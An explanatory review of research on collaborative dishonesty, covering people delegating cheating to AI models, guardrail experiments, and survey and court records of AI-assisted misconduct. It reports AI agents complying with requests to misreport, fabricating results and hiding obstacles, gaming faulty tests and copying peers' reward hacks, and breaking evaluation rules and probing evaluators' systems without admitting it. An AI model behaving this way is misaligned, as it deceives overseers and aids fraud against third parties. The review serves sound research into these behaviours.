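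The drop to 75% under explicit rules surprised the researchers. A principal who enters "6" next to "1" can hardly claim not to know what the program will do. One possible reason, which has little to do with machines, is that a person reporting alone had to enter eight false numbers to cheat fully, because eight of the ten rolls were not sixes, whereas a principal filled in one form that covered all ten rolls. Neither study had a group that made a single decision for all ten rolls without a machine.

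### Asking a machine and asking a person

The third study gets closer to such a comparison, because its principals also delegated to people. In random order, each of 390 participants reported ten rolls themselves, wrote instructions for a human agent, and wrote instructions for a chatbot. One of these three tasks, picked at random, determined their pay. Afterwards they stated which numbers they had wanted each agent to report, and the researchers used these answers to classify the instructions.

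Participants asked for honest reports in about three quarters of their instructions, whether they were writing for a person or a machine. The small difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12), and independent readers of the instructions also saw no difference. The share is close to the 75% under explicit rules, which suggests that much of the fall from 95% comes from delegating at all, or from giving one instruction for all ten rolls. However, these figures come from different groups of participants.

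Having everyone write both instructions could have hidden a modest difference, since a person who has just asked one agent to be honest may want to be consistent with the other. A difference did appear in the fourth study, which used the same design with 695 people and a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0% of the income and machine agents 82.9%. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.001) but small, and as before, people who read the instructions couldn't detect it. The researchers point out that two percentage points would still matter to a tax authority.

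A preference for dishonest machines may appear in people's choice of agent rather than in their written instructions. In a supplementary experiment, principals chose an agent after seeing the agents' past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites a much earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which principals tended to choose whichever human agents would give away the least money. But in the 2022 paper's own game, where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, people who delegated to artificial agents behaved more prosocially. So delegating to a machine doesn't always make people more selfish, and the die-roll results may depend on a lie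 being the only way to earn more.

### Who carries out the request

The larger difference between people and machines was in how they acted on the instructions. In the die-roll version, 975 people served as agents. They could earn five cents for every report that matched what the principal had wanted, up to 50 cents. If the principal asked for ten sixes and only two of the rolls were sixes, an agent who reported truthfully would earn 10 cents instead of 50. GPT-4 received the same instructions along with a description of the task. Human agents didn't know whether the instructions were written for a person or a machine.

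Human and machine agents both nearly always obeyed requests to be honest. The table shows how they responded to the other requests. The machine figures are for GPT-4.

| Request | Agent | Reported honestly | Cheated partly | Cheated fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cheating, die rolls | Human | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| | Machine | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| Partial cheating, die rolls | Human | 72% | 21% | 7% |
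| | Machine | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Full cheating, tax | Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| | Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |
| Partial cheating, tax | Human | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| | Machine | 61% | 30% | 8% |

In about 14 of every 100 die-roll instructions, principals asked for full cheating (one wrote "please cheat for the maximum"). At the rates in the table, human agents would carry out about six of those 14 and GPT-4 about 13, so the same requests would produce roughly twice as much full cheating if sent to GPT-4 instead of people. When Köbis and colleagues gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, GPT-4 still mostly obeyed and many people still refused, so differences in wording don't explain the gap.

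The tax results look similar in the last column, but not in the first. When asked to declare nothing, people and GPT-4 refused outright equally often, declaring the full income in 35% of cases. But 39% of human agents declared part of the income, which GPT-4 almost never did. People were less willing to comply fully, perhaps because the money came out of a donation to a charity.

Requests for partial cheating were harder to carry out because an instruction like "round up a bit" is vague. With die rolls, GPT-4 cheated more than the principal wanted about a quarter of the time, which is a different failure from obeying a dishonest request.

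### Which guardrails worked

Like GPT-4, other models usually complied with requests for full cheating. With no added safeguard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of these requests on die rolls, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. All four models also complied with most such requests in the tax task, though less often.

The researchers then tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages. The most general reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. ChatGPT had condensed it from the values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic publish. A more specific message described misreporting the die as dishonest. The bluntest read, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The researchers put the message either in the system prompt, where a company puts standing instructions that users don't see, or at the end of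 the principal's text.

The outright ban worked best by far when it came at the end of the principal's text. Across the four models, it cut the odds of complying with a request to cheat by more than 99% with die rolls and by about 94% with taxes. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations of wording and position. The three newer models still complied with most die-roll requests unless the ban came at the end of the principal's text. They were easier to restrain in the tax task. Except with Llama, all three wordings led to mostly honest tax declarations when placed at the end of the principal's text. The specific reminder in the system prompt had no detectable effect in the tax task.

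Köbis and colleagues suspect that the newer models had stronger training to please users. They may be right, but comparing one old model with three new ones from three companies can't separate the effect of age from the models' other differences.

The most effective guardrail was a ban on the specific form of cheating, placed in the part of the prompt that the user controls, but someone who wants a false tax return won't add a sentence forbidding it. A company could add the ban automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to know in advance what cheating looks like in each task. A general appeal to ethics can be written without that knowledge, but it was among the less effective options.

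### How well the results carry over to 2026

No direct replication of these experiments appears to have been published. The four models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have rerun the die-roll or tax tests on 2026 models. The finding about principals should remain fairly reliable, because people don't change with each model release. But the compliance rates are specific to the products tested, and there is no good reason to expect the same 98% from a current model.

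The problem may not have gone away. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which frontier models working as autonomous agents assisted fraud. These case studies show that models can do this but not how often they do, so they can't replace a rerun of the original test.

The evidence on principals also has limits. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the dice. Showing the rolls on screen probably discouraged lying among people who reported for themselves, widening the gap between them and delegators. The tax study lost 257 participants whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task and asked the agent to apply the tax or change its rate. After trying every option, 74% of participants in both of the later studies, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such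 a task themselves next time. If people act on that preference, easy delegation may produce less cheating than the rates among delegators suggest. Köbis and colleagues worry instead that as delegation gets easier and more common, total cheating could grow even if nobody becomes less honest.

### Agents that cheat without a request

In the experiments so far, the AI cheated because someone told it to, and the principal profited. An AI agent can also cheat on its own initiative, and may then deceive the principal.

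Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles, such as a broken tool or a source that didn't match the request. The agents typically guessed a result, substituted another source or fabricated a file instead of reporting the obstacle. Telling the agents not to do this helped only a little. A user who passes on such a result in good faith makes an honest error, as they would with a sales figure invented by a chatbot, but here the agent had seen the obstacle and covered it up.

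The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for similar behaviour in its tests of hacking skill. Each test hides a string of characters in a simulated computer system, and the model has to break in and find it while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as any shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Common examples, which nobody had prompted, were searching the internet for the solution and attacking a machine that wasn't the target.

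All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. With that many runs, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is too large to put down to chance, but the differences between adjacent rates could be due to chance. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and thinks training matters more than ability.

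These rates are probably too low, because AISI used another AI model to flag cheating in the runs and says it may have missed some. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut either. In one test, which had no honest solution because AISI had misconfigured it, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more serious episode later that July, when agents under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

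The 14% rate is hard to compare with the rates for people reporting dice rolls, because the tasks required hacking. The models were already doing something that would be forbidden elsewhere, and the experiment tested only where they stopped. But the results do weaken the view that an agent is a neutral tool, exactly as honest as its instructions.

### How one agent's shortcut becomes another's

Companies increasingly run agents in groups that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agent sessions, on what happens when one agent in such a group cheats. Each agent got a programming problem and a set of automatic tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to special-case the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish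 the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to having teammates. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. When single agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

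Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That contrast probably exaggerates the influence of the example, because a team whose record was still clean after a round was one whose members had already resisted. Vaid got a fairer comparison by planting cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
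|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single example made all three models cheat much more. The effect is most striking for GPT-4.1, which seldom cheated without the example.

Agents could copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed, or because its code works. Several of the experiments try to separate these reasons. Adding only a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so approval matters, but copying remained common without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Agents also copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. An agent that can't pass a test may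 therefore need little social encouragement to copy code that does.

Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly when the agent stayed in the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in that conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network without labelling any code "accepted". In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

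A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating if it came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

### Why another experiment found a much smaller effect

Cheating seems much less contagious in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, which also used coding tasks with a faulty test. Its 420 teams each had three AI agents and a scripted teammate. Averaged over seven models, 62.9% of agents cheated when the teammate was silent, 66.2% when it announced that it had cheated, and 55.7% when it said it had left the test failing and explained why. Nearly all of the difference between these conditions came from models that cheated only some of the time, especially DeepSeek.

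Several differences in design could account for this. The agents all had different tasks, so they couldn't reuse the teammate's code. They had to open a chat to read the teammate's message, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In 86% of its runs, Sol had already written the wrong answer into its code before the teammate said anything. Cheating rates also started much higher, which left less room for an increase. Every agent read that it had already failed three times and that its task would be accepted when all tests passed. The second statement resembles the sentence that set off cheating in Vaid's teams. The rules banned editing the test file but, unlike Vaid's, did not mention special-casing, so some of what this experiment counts as cheating is closer to exploiting a loophole.

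A bad example did change how the agents that cheated explained themselves. After the teammate's confession, 13.7% of them called cheating normal practice, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Some cited a "team norm" after a single message from a stranger. As with the people who read dishonest advice, these agents could have decided to cheat first and found the excuse afterwards.

The two experiments had similar results for the current Claude models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in either, and in Vaid's it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the other experiment, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 told the user about the teammate's cheating in about 87% to 97% of their final reports, while no other model did so in more than 20%. Not all Claude models behave this way. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied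 teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 was one of the models that broke AISI's rules. Four fifths of Vaid's sessions used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the detailed results about labels, networks and warnings mostly describe that model.

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the bad example and controlled which agents could see it. This is a clear advantage over the pooled data on pairs of people, where nobody controlled what the first partner did. The experiments show that an agent's honesty can depend on what other agents have left in a shared folder. But every member of these teams was an AI, so the results don't show how a person in the same team would react.

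### How far delegation is teamwork

A principal who has a machine misreport die rolls is cheating alone under the strict definition of collaborative dishonesty, because GPT-4 earned nothing for reporting sixes and lost nothing by refusing. The principal also can't think of the lie as a favour to a partner, so concern for others cannot explain why people asked machines to cheat more than they cheated themselves. Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the deniability that vague instructions provide.

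The human agents were a little closer to being teammates, because they received a fee for doing as the principal wanted, but they got no share of what the lie brought in. Half of them gave up most of that fee to report honest rolls. The second person in the pair often stopped the lie here, whereas in Jena the second person usually helped it along. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but it would be worth testing whether human agents would refuse as often if they split the proceeds with the principal. If they didn't, their advantage over machines would shrink in the situations where fraud is most tempting. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no room for collusion, and they leave teams of people and machines to future research.

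Delegation looks more like teamwork when the agent cheats unasked and the principal finds out. Suppose an agent makes up a figure in a report, and the employee who asked for the report notices before the deadline. She can send it back or submit it under her own name. Her choice resembles the second mover's in the dyadic die-roll task after the first mover has falsely reported a six. No participant in these experiments faced that choice.

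## Surveys and records of work produced with AI

Outside the laboratory, people face that choice whenever an AI writes something false or forbidden and they must decide whether to hand it in. Surveys, software logs and court orders record some of these decisions. These people have grades, jobs and lawsuits at stake, but nobody assigned them at random to work with or without an AI. People who choose to use one may be more or less honest than people who don't, and none of the settings below has a matched group doing the same work alone.

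### Cheating before and after chatbots

Overall cheating in American high schools apparently didn't rise after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, as it should have if chatbots had made many students dishonest. Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford's Graduate School of Education, summarises a before-and-after study by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which reported cheating stayed relatively stable, although some kinds changed. Challenge Success' *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a follow-up survey of 4,354 students at six high schools, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, also found no change in the overall pattern.

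Later surveys showed a similar result but also a shift in how students cheat. *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (Challenge Success, 2026) covers 13,524 students in early 2024, 22,460 in the following school year and 6,499 in autumn 2025. Most kinds of cheating held steady, but fewer students worked together when told to work alone, slightly fewer copied homework, and slightly more used AI without permission. Challenge Success suggests that AI may be replacing the friend who used to help.

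If that is right, the total doesn't show the most relevant change, because a student who asks a chatbot instead of a classmate still cheats as often as before. The evidence for such a switch is weak, though. The changes were small, the samples may have come from different schools, and the first survey to ask about AI came more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

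Students probably underreport cheating in any year. Surveys from different years can still be compared if the underreporting is constant, but not if students change what they call cheating. Students who come to see chatbot help as normal may stop reporting it, so the reported rate could stay level while behaviour changed.

The largest university survey covered more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities in spring 2024. Igor Chirikov, who led it, told Kapoor, a writer at UC Berkeley, that the researchers had asked about cheating indirectly to make it easier for students to answer honestly. Such methods usually estimate a group's cheating rate without revealing whether any one person cheated, as the die-roll task does. At least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users, but Chirikov doesn't know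 whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

He also calls the 9% conservative, partly because students had to recognise that a use was forbidden, and rules differed between courses. In other surveys designed to reduce embarrassment, estimates of the share of college students who had used AI to cheat ranged from 20% to 34%. This wide range suggests that estimates depend heavily on when and how researchers ask.

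Students think cheating by others is far more common. Nearly 60% of teenagers told the Pew Research Center that students at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often", according to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Pew didn't ask whether they themselves had used chatbots to write essays. The figure doesn't measure the share of students who cheat, because hundreds of teenagers could be thinking of the same few classmates.

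Common Sense Media found that, among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 63% had got an answer from it and 77% had used it for help without getting an answer. Many had therefore done both, so students don't divide neatly into cheats and honest users.

### What software logs add

Researchers can avoid the problems of self-report by measuring what students do. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform run by McGraw Hill, where most of the authors work. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen. A general change in students or teaching should affect both kinds of problem, whereas help from a chatbot should mainly speed up the word problems.

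Before ChatGPT, the gap between the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems changed little. In the eleven quarters after its release, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students. The relative time did not change detectably among ten-year-olds, who presumably had less access to chatbots.

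A placement test that decides which college mathematics course a student can enter gives better evidence of cheating than faster homework does, since some teachers allow AI for homework. Some students take the test under supervision and others don't. Response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems among unsupervised students, and didn't change among supervised ones.

On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems, which suggests that students had learned less. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A change in teaching or in the students would not easily explain both results, so the unsupervised scores probably overstated what many students knew. The logs don't record which students used AI or whether they thought it was allowed, so they can't be used to calculate a cheating rate.

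They do make the stable survey results less reassuring. Rismanchian and colleagues suggest that self-reports may have missed a real change because students want to look good and don't agree on what counts as misuse. Both sets of results could also be accurate if students now use AI for work they would once have copied from a friend.

Official misconduct figures are unlikely to settle whether human–AI teams cheat more than individuals. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of the procedures at all 140 UK universities, found that universities increasingly rely on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions of misconduct. A university that depends on such admissions will mostly count the students who confess. Detection software also makes errors. Chirikov points out that work can look AI-written when it isn't, and that students can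 buy tools that disguise AI text as human.

### Hidden AI use at work

The largest workplace figures come from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and its workplace questions went to more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School. Among employees who used AI:

- 57% had hidden their use of it or presented its output as their own.
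- 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it.
- 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it.
- 56% had used it without knowing whether they were allowed to.

These percentages include people who answered "rarely". Forty-two percent said they relied on unevaluated output at least sometimes, and another 24% said they did so rarely. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers think it may understate misuse.

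The survey question behind the 57% covers both harmless and deceptive ways of presenting AI output as one's own, so the figure isn't a rate of cheating. Probably nobody minds if a manager signs a routine letter drafted by ChatGPT, but a job applicant who submits a writing test drafted the same way has deceived the employer. Only about two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether it had one.

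Employees reported misuse, such as uploading company information to public tools, most often where the employer had banned generative AI (67%) and least often where it had no policy (33%). The researchers suggest that bans may not work. The difference could also arise because any use breaks a ban, while an employee without a policy has few rules to break, or because some employers introduced bans in response to misuse. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

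The 56% figure for mistakes is not evidence of deceit either, since an employee can be open about using AI and still make an AI-related mistake.

### AI writing in research papers

Scientific journals have clearer rules on AI use than most employers. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, said that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. It also told journals to require authors to disclose any AI assistance.

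As with die rolls, detection works better for the literature as a whole than for a single paper. In a 2025 paper, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues analysed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that words favoured by chatbots, such as "delves", suddenly became far more common after ChatGPT's release. From the excess, they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Finding such a word in one abstract doesn't prove that a language model was used on it.

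That estimate is a minimum and is now two years out of date. It also doesn't measure how often authors concealed their use of AI, because the method doesn't identify which authors used it. Even undisclosed use may have changed only the wording. A scientist who asks a chatbot to correct her English may break a disclosure rule without making up any results.

### Invented citations in court

Court records are more useful for telling deceit from carelessness, because a judge often asks the person responsible to explain. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions about AI-invented material, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports 2,203 matters in a public tracker of this kind, 1,264 of them from 2026.

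Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 2,184 entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

More lawyers now use AI, and part of the rise may come from better detection, because judges and opponents have learned to look for its mistakes. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed, so we can't calculate an error rate. Charlotin notes that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. It mainly contains decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

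The database does not record intent, and punishment is a poor proxy for it. Vaquill counted 116 professional sanctions among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, or about 20%, but courts can discipline a lawyer for failing to check a brief, so that figure does not measure how many lied. Charlotin also told Bloomberg Government, in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, that invented citations are often only one of many reasons for a sanction. He added that many of the self-represented people fined for litigating with AI are also vexatious litigants.

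Most of the false citations probably began as carelessness rather than deceit, since an opponent can check a citation in minutes. People with no client to help, such as judges and arbitrators, have also filed them. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), in figures updated to April 2026, counts 16 judges, and a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. Specialised products don't remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which AI legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they looked up documents before answering.

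Deceit is easier to find in what lawyers did after the error came to light. Vaquill describes several examples:

- In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.
- A Colorado lawyer discovered the false citations before a hearing, didn't tell the court, and then blamed an intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day, most of which the court stayed.
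- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the legal claims that the cases had supported. The court called this a cover-up.

*You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, an Ars Technica review of sanctioned lawyers, found that the most common excuse was not knowing that anyone had used AI on the filing. Some of these lawyers were presumably telling the truth, but judges concluded that others had lied. In a New York case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer blamed viruses and malware, and the court fined him $1,500.

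A lawyer who suspects that a citation may be false and deliberately doesn't check it is engaging in conscious avoidance, which falls between an honest mistake and a lie. This has become harder to excuse as warnings have multiplied. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists guidance from the American Bar Association and several states since 2024 telling lawyers to understand AI's limits before using it on a client's case. But a lawyer can know that chatbots invent cases without suspecting a particular citation, and court records seldom show what a lawyer suspected at the time.

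In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Serious consequences were more common when the lawyer had given a misleading explanation or blamed someone else, and less common after a prompt admission. The lawyers who made excuses may also have made worse errors. But if the pattern reflects how courts respond to candour, lying about a careless mistake usually makes the consequences worse for the lawyer.

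No published count appears to separate carelessness from dishonesty across the whole database. Where the record is clear, it seems that when people lied, they typically did so after the false citation had been made, about how it got there or who knew about it.

### When people stop answering "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know an answer can leave it blank, but an AI makes it easy to give a false one instead. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

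In the first two experiments, participants could ask for advice on each question. The second used stored answers because the live model had sometimes failed to respond. The other three varied whether accuracy affected pay. When it did, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
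|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live advice | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, stored advice | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version. It also lowered the share of correct answers, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right by themselves. Yet in experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, average confidence without money at stake rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

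The payments in experiment 3 help rule out dishonesty as an explanation, because wrong answers lost people money, whereas a false report in the die-roll task earns it. The people giving wrong answers also had nobody to deceive. If we treat the correct answers as a share of all six questions, people with money at stake answered about 32% of the questions wrong without AI and 76% with it. At those rates, the average person lost about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

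AI did not weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted it would. In the last two experiments, money made people with AI slightly more willing to say they didn't know, and in the two where asking for advice was optional, it made them ask less often. They still declined far less often than people without AI. The stakes were only a few cents, so the experiments don't show what people would do if they could lose a job or a lawsuit.

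The size of the effect depends on the study's design. Answering more questions would be sensible with a reliable AI, and nobody knows whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent. Some newer models answered most of the film questions correctly much of the time. The researchers also counted blank boxes and random typing as declining to answer, so the AI may partly have helped people who couldn't be bothered to type a guess. Even so, this is better evidence about cause than any of the workplace or court figures, because the researchers randomly chose who had the AI.

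It also plausibly explains how an invented citation ends up in a brief. Before chatbots, a lawyer who couldn't find a supporting case had to drop the argument or admit its weakness. Now a chatbot can supply one with a name, a court and a date, and she may never notice that she has stopped looking. This carelessness can produce as many false statements as lying does.

### How the records compare with the experiments

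The high-school surveys don't show the kind of increase in cheating that the delegation experiments might lead us to expect, perhaps partly because students already had other ways to cheat. Participants in the die-roll studies couldn't copy from a friend, so delegating to a machine gave them a new way to misreport. A student who used to copy chemistry homework may just use a chatbot instead. The pooled data on human teams are another reason to be cautious about applying laboratory results elsewhere, since groups lied much less in the field than in the laboratory.

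The logs from the mathematics platform agree better with the experiments. Students' behaviour changed where they could use AI unobserved and didn't change under supervision. But this shows the effect of having an opportunity to cheat, and friends able and willing to help with algebra might have had the same effect if enough students had them.

Sanctioned lawyers loosely resemble the principals who set a dial towards profit, because both can blame something else for producing the false statement. But the principals could cheat deliberately without typing a false number, whereas many lawyers seem to have looked for someone to blame only after a judge asked. Their excuses are therefore weak evidence that deniability tempted them to file false citations.

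Only the Challenge Success surveys cover human partners, and they don't track individual students as they switch between human help and AI. A better survey would have the same students report, several times a year, which assignments they had done alone, with a classmate or with a chatbot, and what the teacher had allowed for each. It would still rely on self-reports, but it could show whether students who start using a chatbot cheat more often or just use it instead of asking their friends.

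## Why a partner changes how much people cheat

The surveys and court records show that people hand in false work, but they provide little evidence of why a partner would make someone more willing to do so. Researchers have proposed several reasons, nearly all for human partners, and some of these imply that a machine partner would make people less willing to cheat. This section first considers how a team can lie more than its members would alone without anyone becoming less honest.

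### When the team changes but the people don't

Suppose, for illustration, that each person would lie in 30% of cases whatever anyone else does. If one willing member is enough for the pair to lie, the pair is honest only when both members are, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, so it lies in 51%. If both must agree, the pair lies in only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Now suppose one person is replaced with an AI that goes along with a lie 90% of the time.

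| Illustrative team | One willing member is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% | 30% |
| Two people | 51% | 9% |
| A person and an AI | 93% | 27% |

When both partners must agree to lie, replacing a human partner with an AI triples the rate of lying, because the human would have blocked most of the lies. A person paired with the AI still lies less than a person alone, because the AI refuses one time in ten. Throughout the table, a person is willing to lie 30% of the time.

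In the delegation experiments, GPT-4 carried out more of the requests for full cheating than human agents did.

Larger groups may also lie more partly because they are more likely to include someone willing to start a lie. In the video-call experiment by Muehlheusser and colleagues, 16% of pairs lied, compared with 38% of groups of five. If one willing member could always bring the others along, the rate for pairs would imply that about 8% of people were willing, and that about 35% of groups of five would lie, which is close to the actual rate. But every member had to enter the agreed report, so this explanation still requires the others to have changed their behaviour by going along with a lie they would not have started.

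Composition can't explain the result in Jena. Player B alone decides whether the reports match, because B sees A's number and can copy it whether or not it is true. If partners had no influence, B players should have reported matches about as often as people who played both parts, but they reported them far more often. A's high reports made a match worth more, but people playing both parts could raise its value in the same way. In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, an experiment with partners who met face to face, players in B's position also lied more in pairs than alone, while those in A's position lied equally in both settings.

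### A lie that helps someone else

If people cheat more in teams because they want to help a teammate, they should lie more when their partner also gains than when only they do. *Collaborative Dishonesty: Children Are More Likely to Cheat When They Benefit Together* (2025) tested this in schools. Each child had a partner, went behind a barrier and rolled 25 dice over five rounds. Every die had a star on one side, and each reported star earned two stickers. Children who benefited together with their partner cheated more than those who won stickers only for themselves. All the children had a partner, so simply having one can't explain the difference.

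The evidence from adults is mixed. In Jena, B players lied even when only A players profited. In Munich, however, shared pay made no detectable difference once people could talk, and in Bonn and Cologne, a one-way benefit to a partner hardly raised the numbers people reported.

Karg, Kim and colleagues found a larger effect in *Collaborative Cheating in Hierarchical Teams* (2022). They had 416 Americans report die rolls to a leader, who could check a report or let it pass. Participants believed the leader was a person, but it was a program that checked a quarter of all reports above 3. An unchecked lie paid the leader as much as the participant in one group, and cost the leader nearly everything from that round in the other. When the leader profited too, participants lied in 42% of the rounds where they could gain from it, compared with 27% when the leader lost.

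Some of that gap probably comes from fear of being caught. A leader who loses money has a reason to check, and the gap narrowed over ten rounds as participants learned how often their leader checked. The experiment also had no group in which the leader's pay stayed the same, so it can't separate the wish to help a leader from reluctance to harm one.

If people lie more because a partner benefits, they should lie less with an AI that earns nothing than with a human partner, as the sharing games also suggest. But a human beneficiary can also discourage lying. Weisel and Shalvi point out that a person may hold back to avoid forcing unwanted profits on a partner and making them an accomplice, a worry that doesn't arise with an AI.

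Cheating can also become easier when it benefits someone outside the team. Mokos and colleagues found that a charity donation that cost the players nothing made dishonesty easier.

### A partner's lie as an invitation

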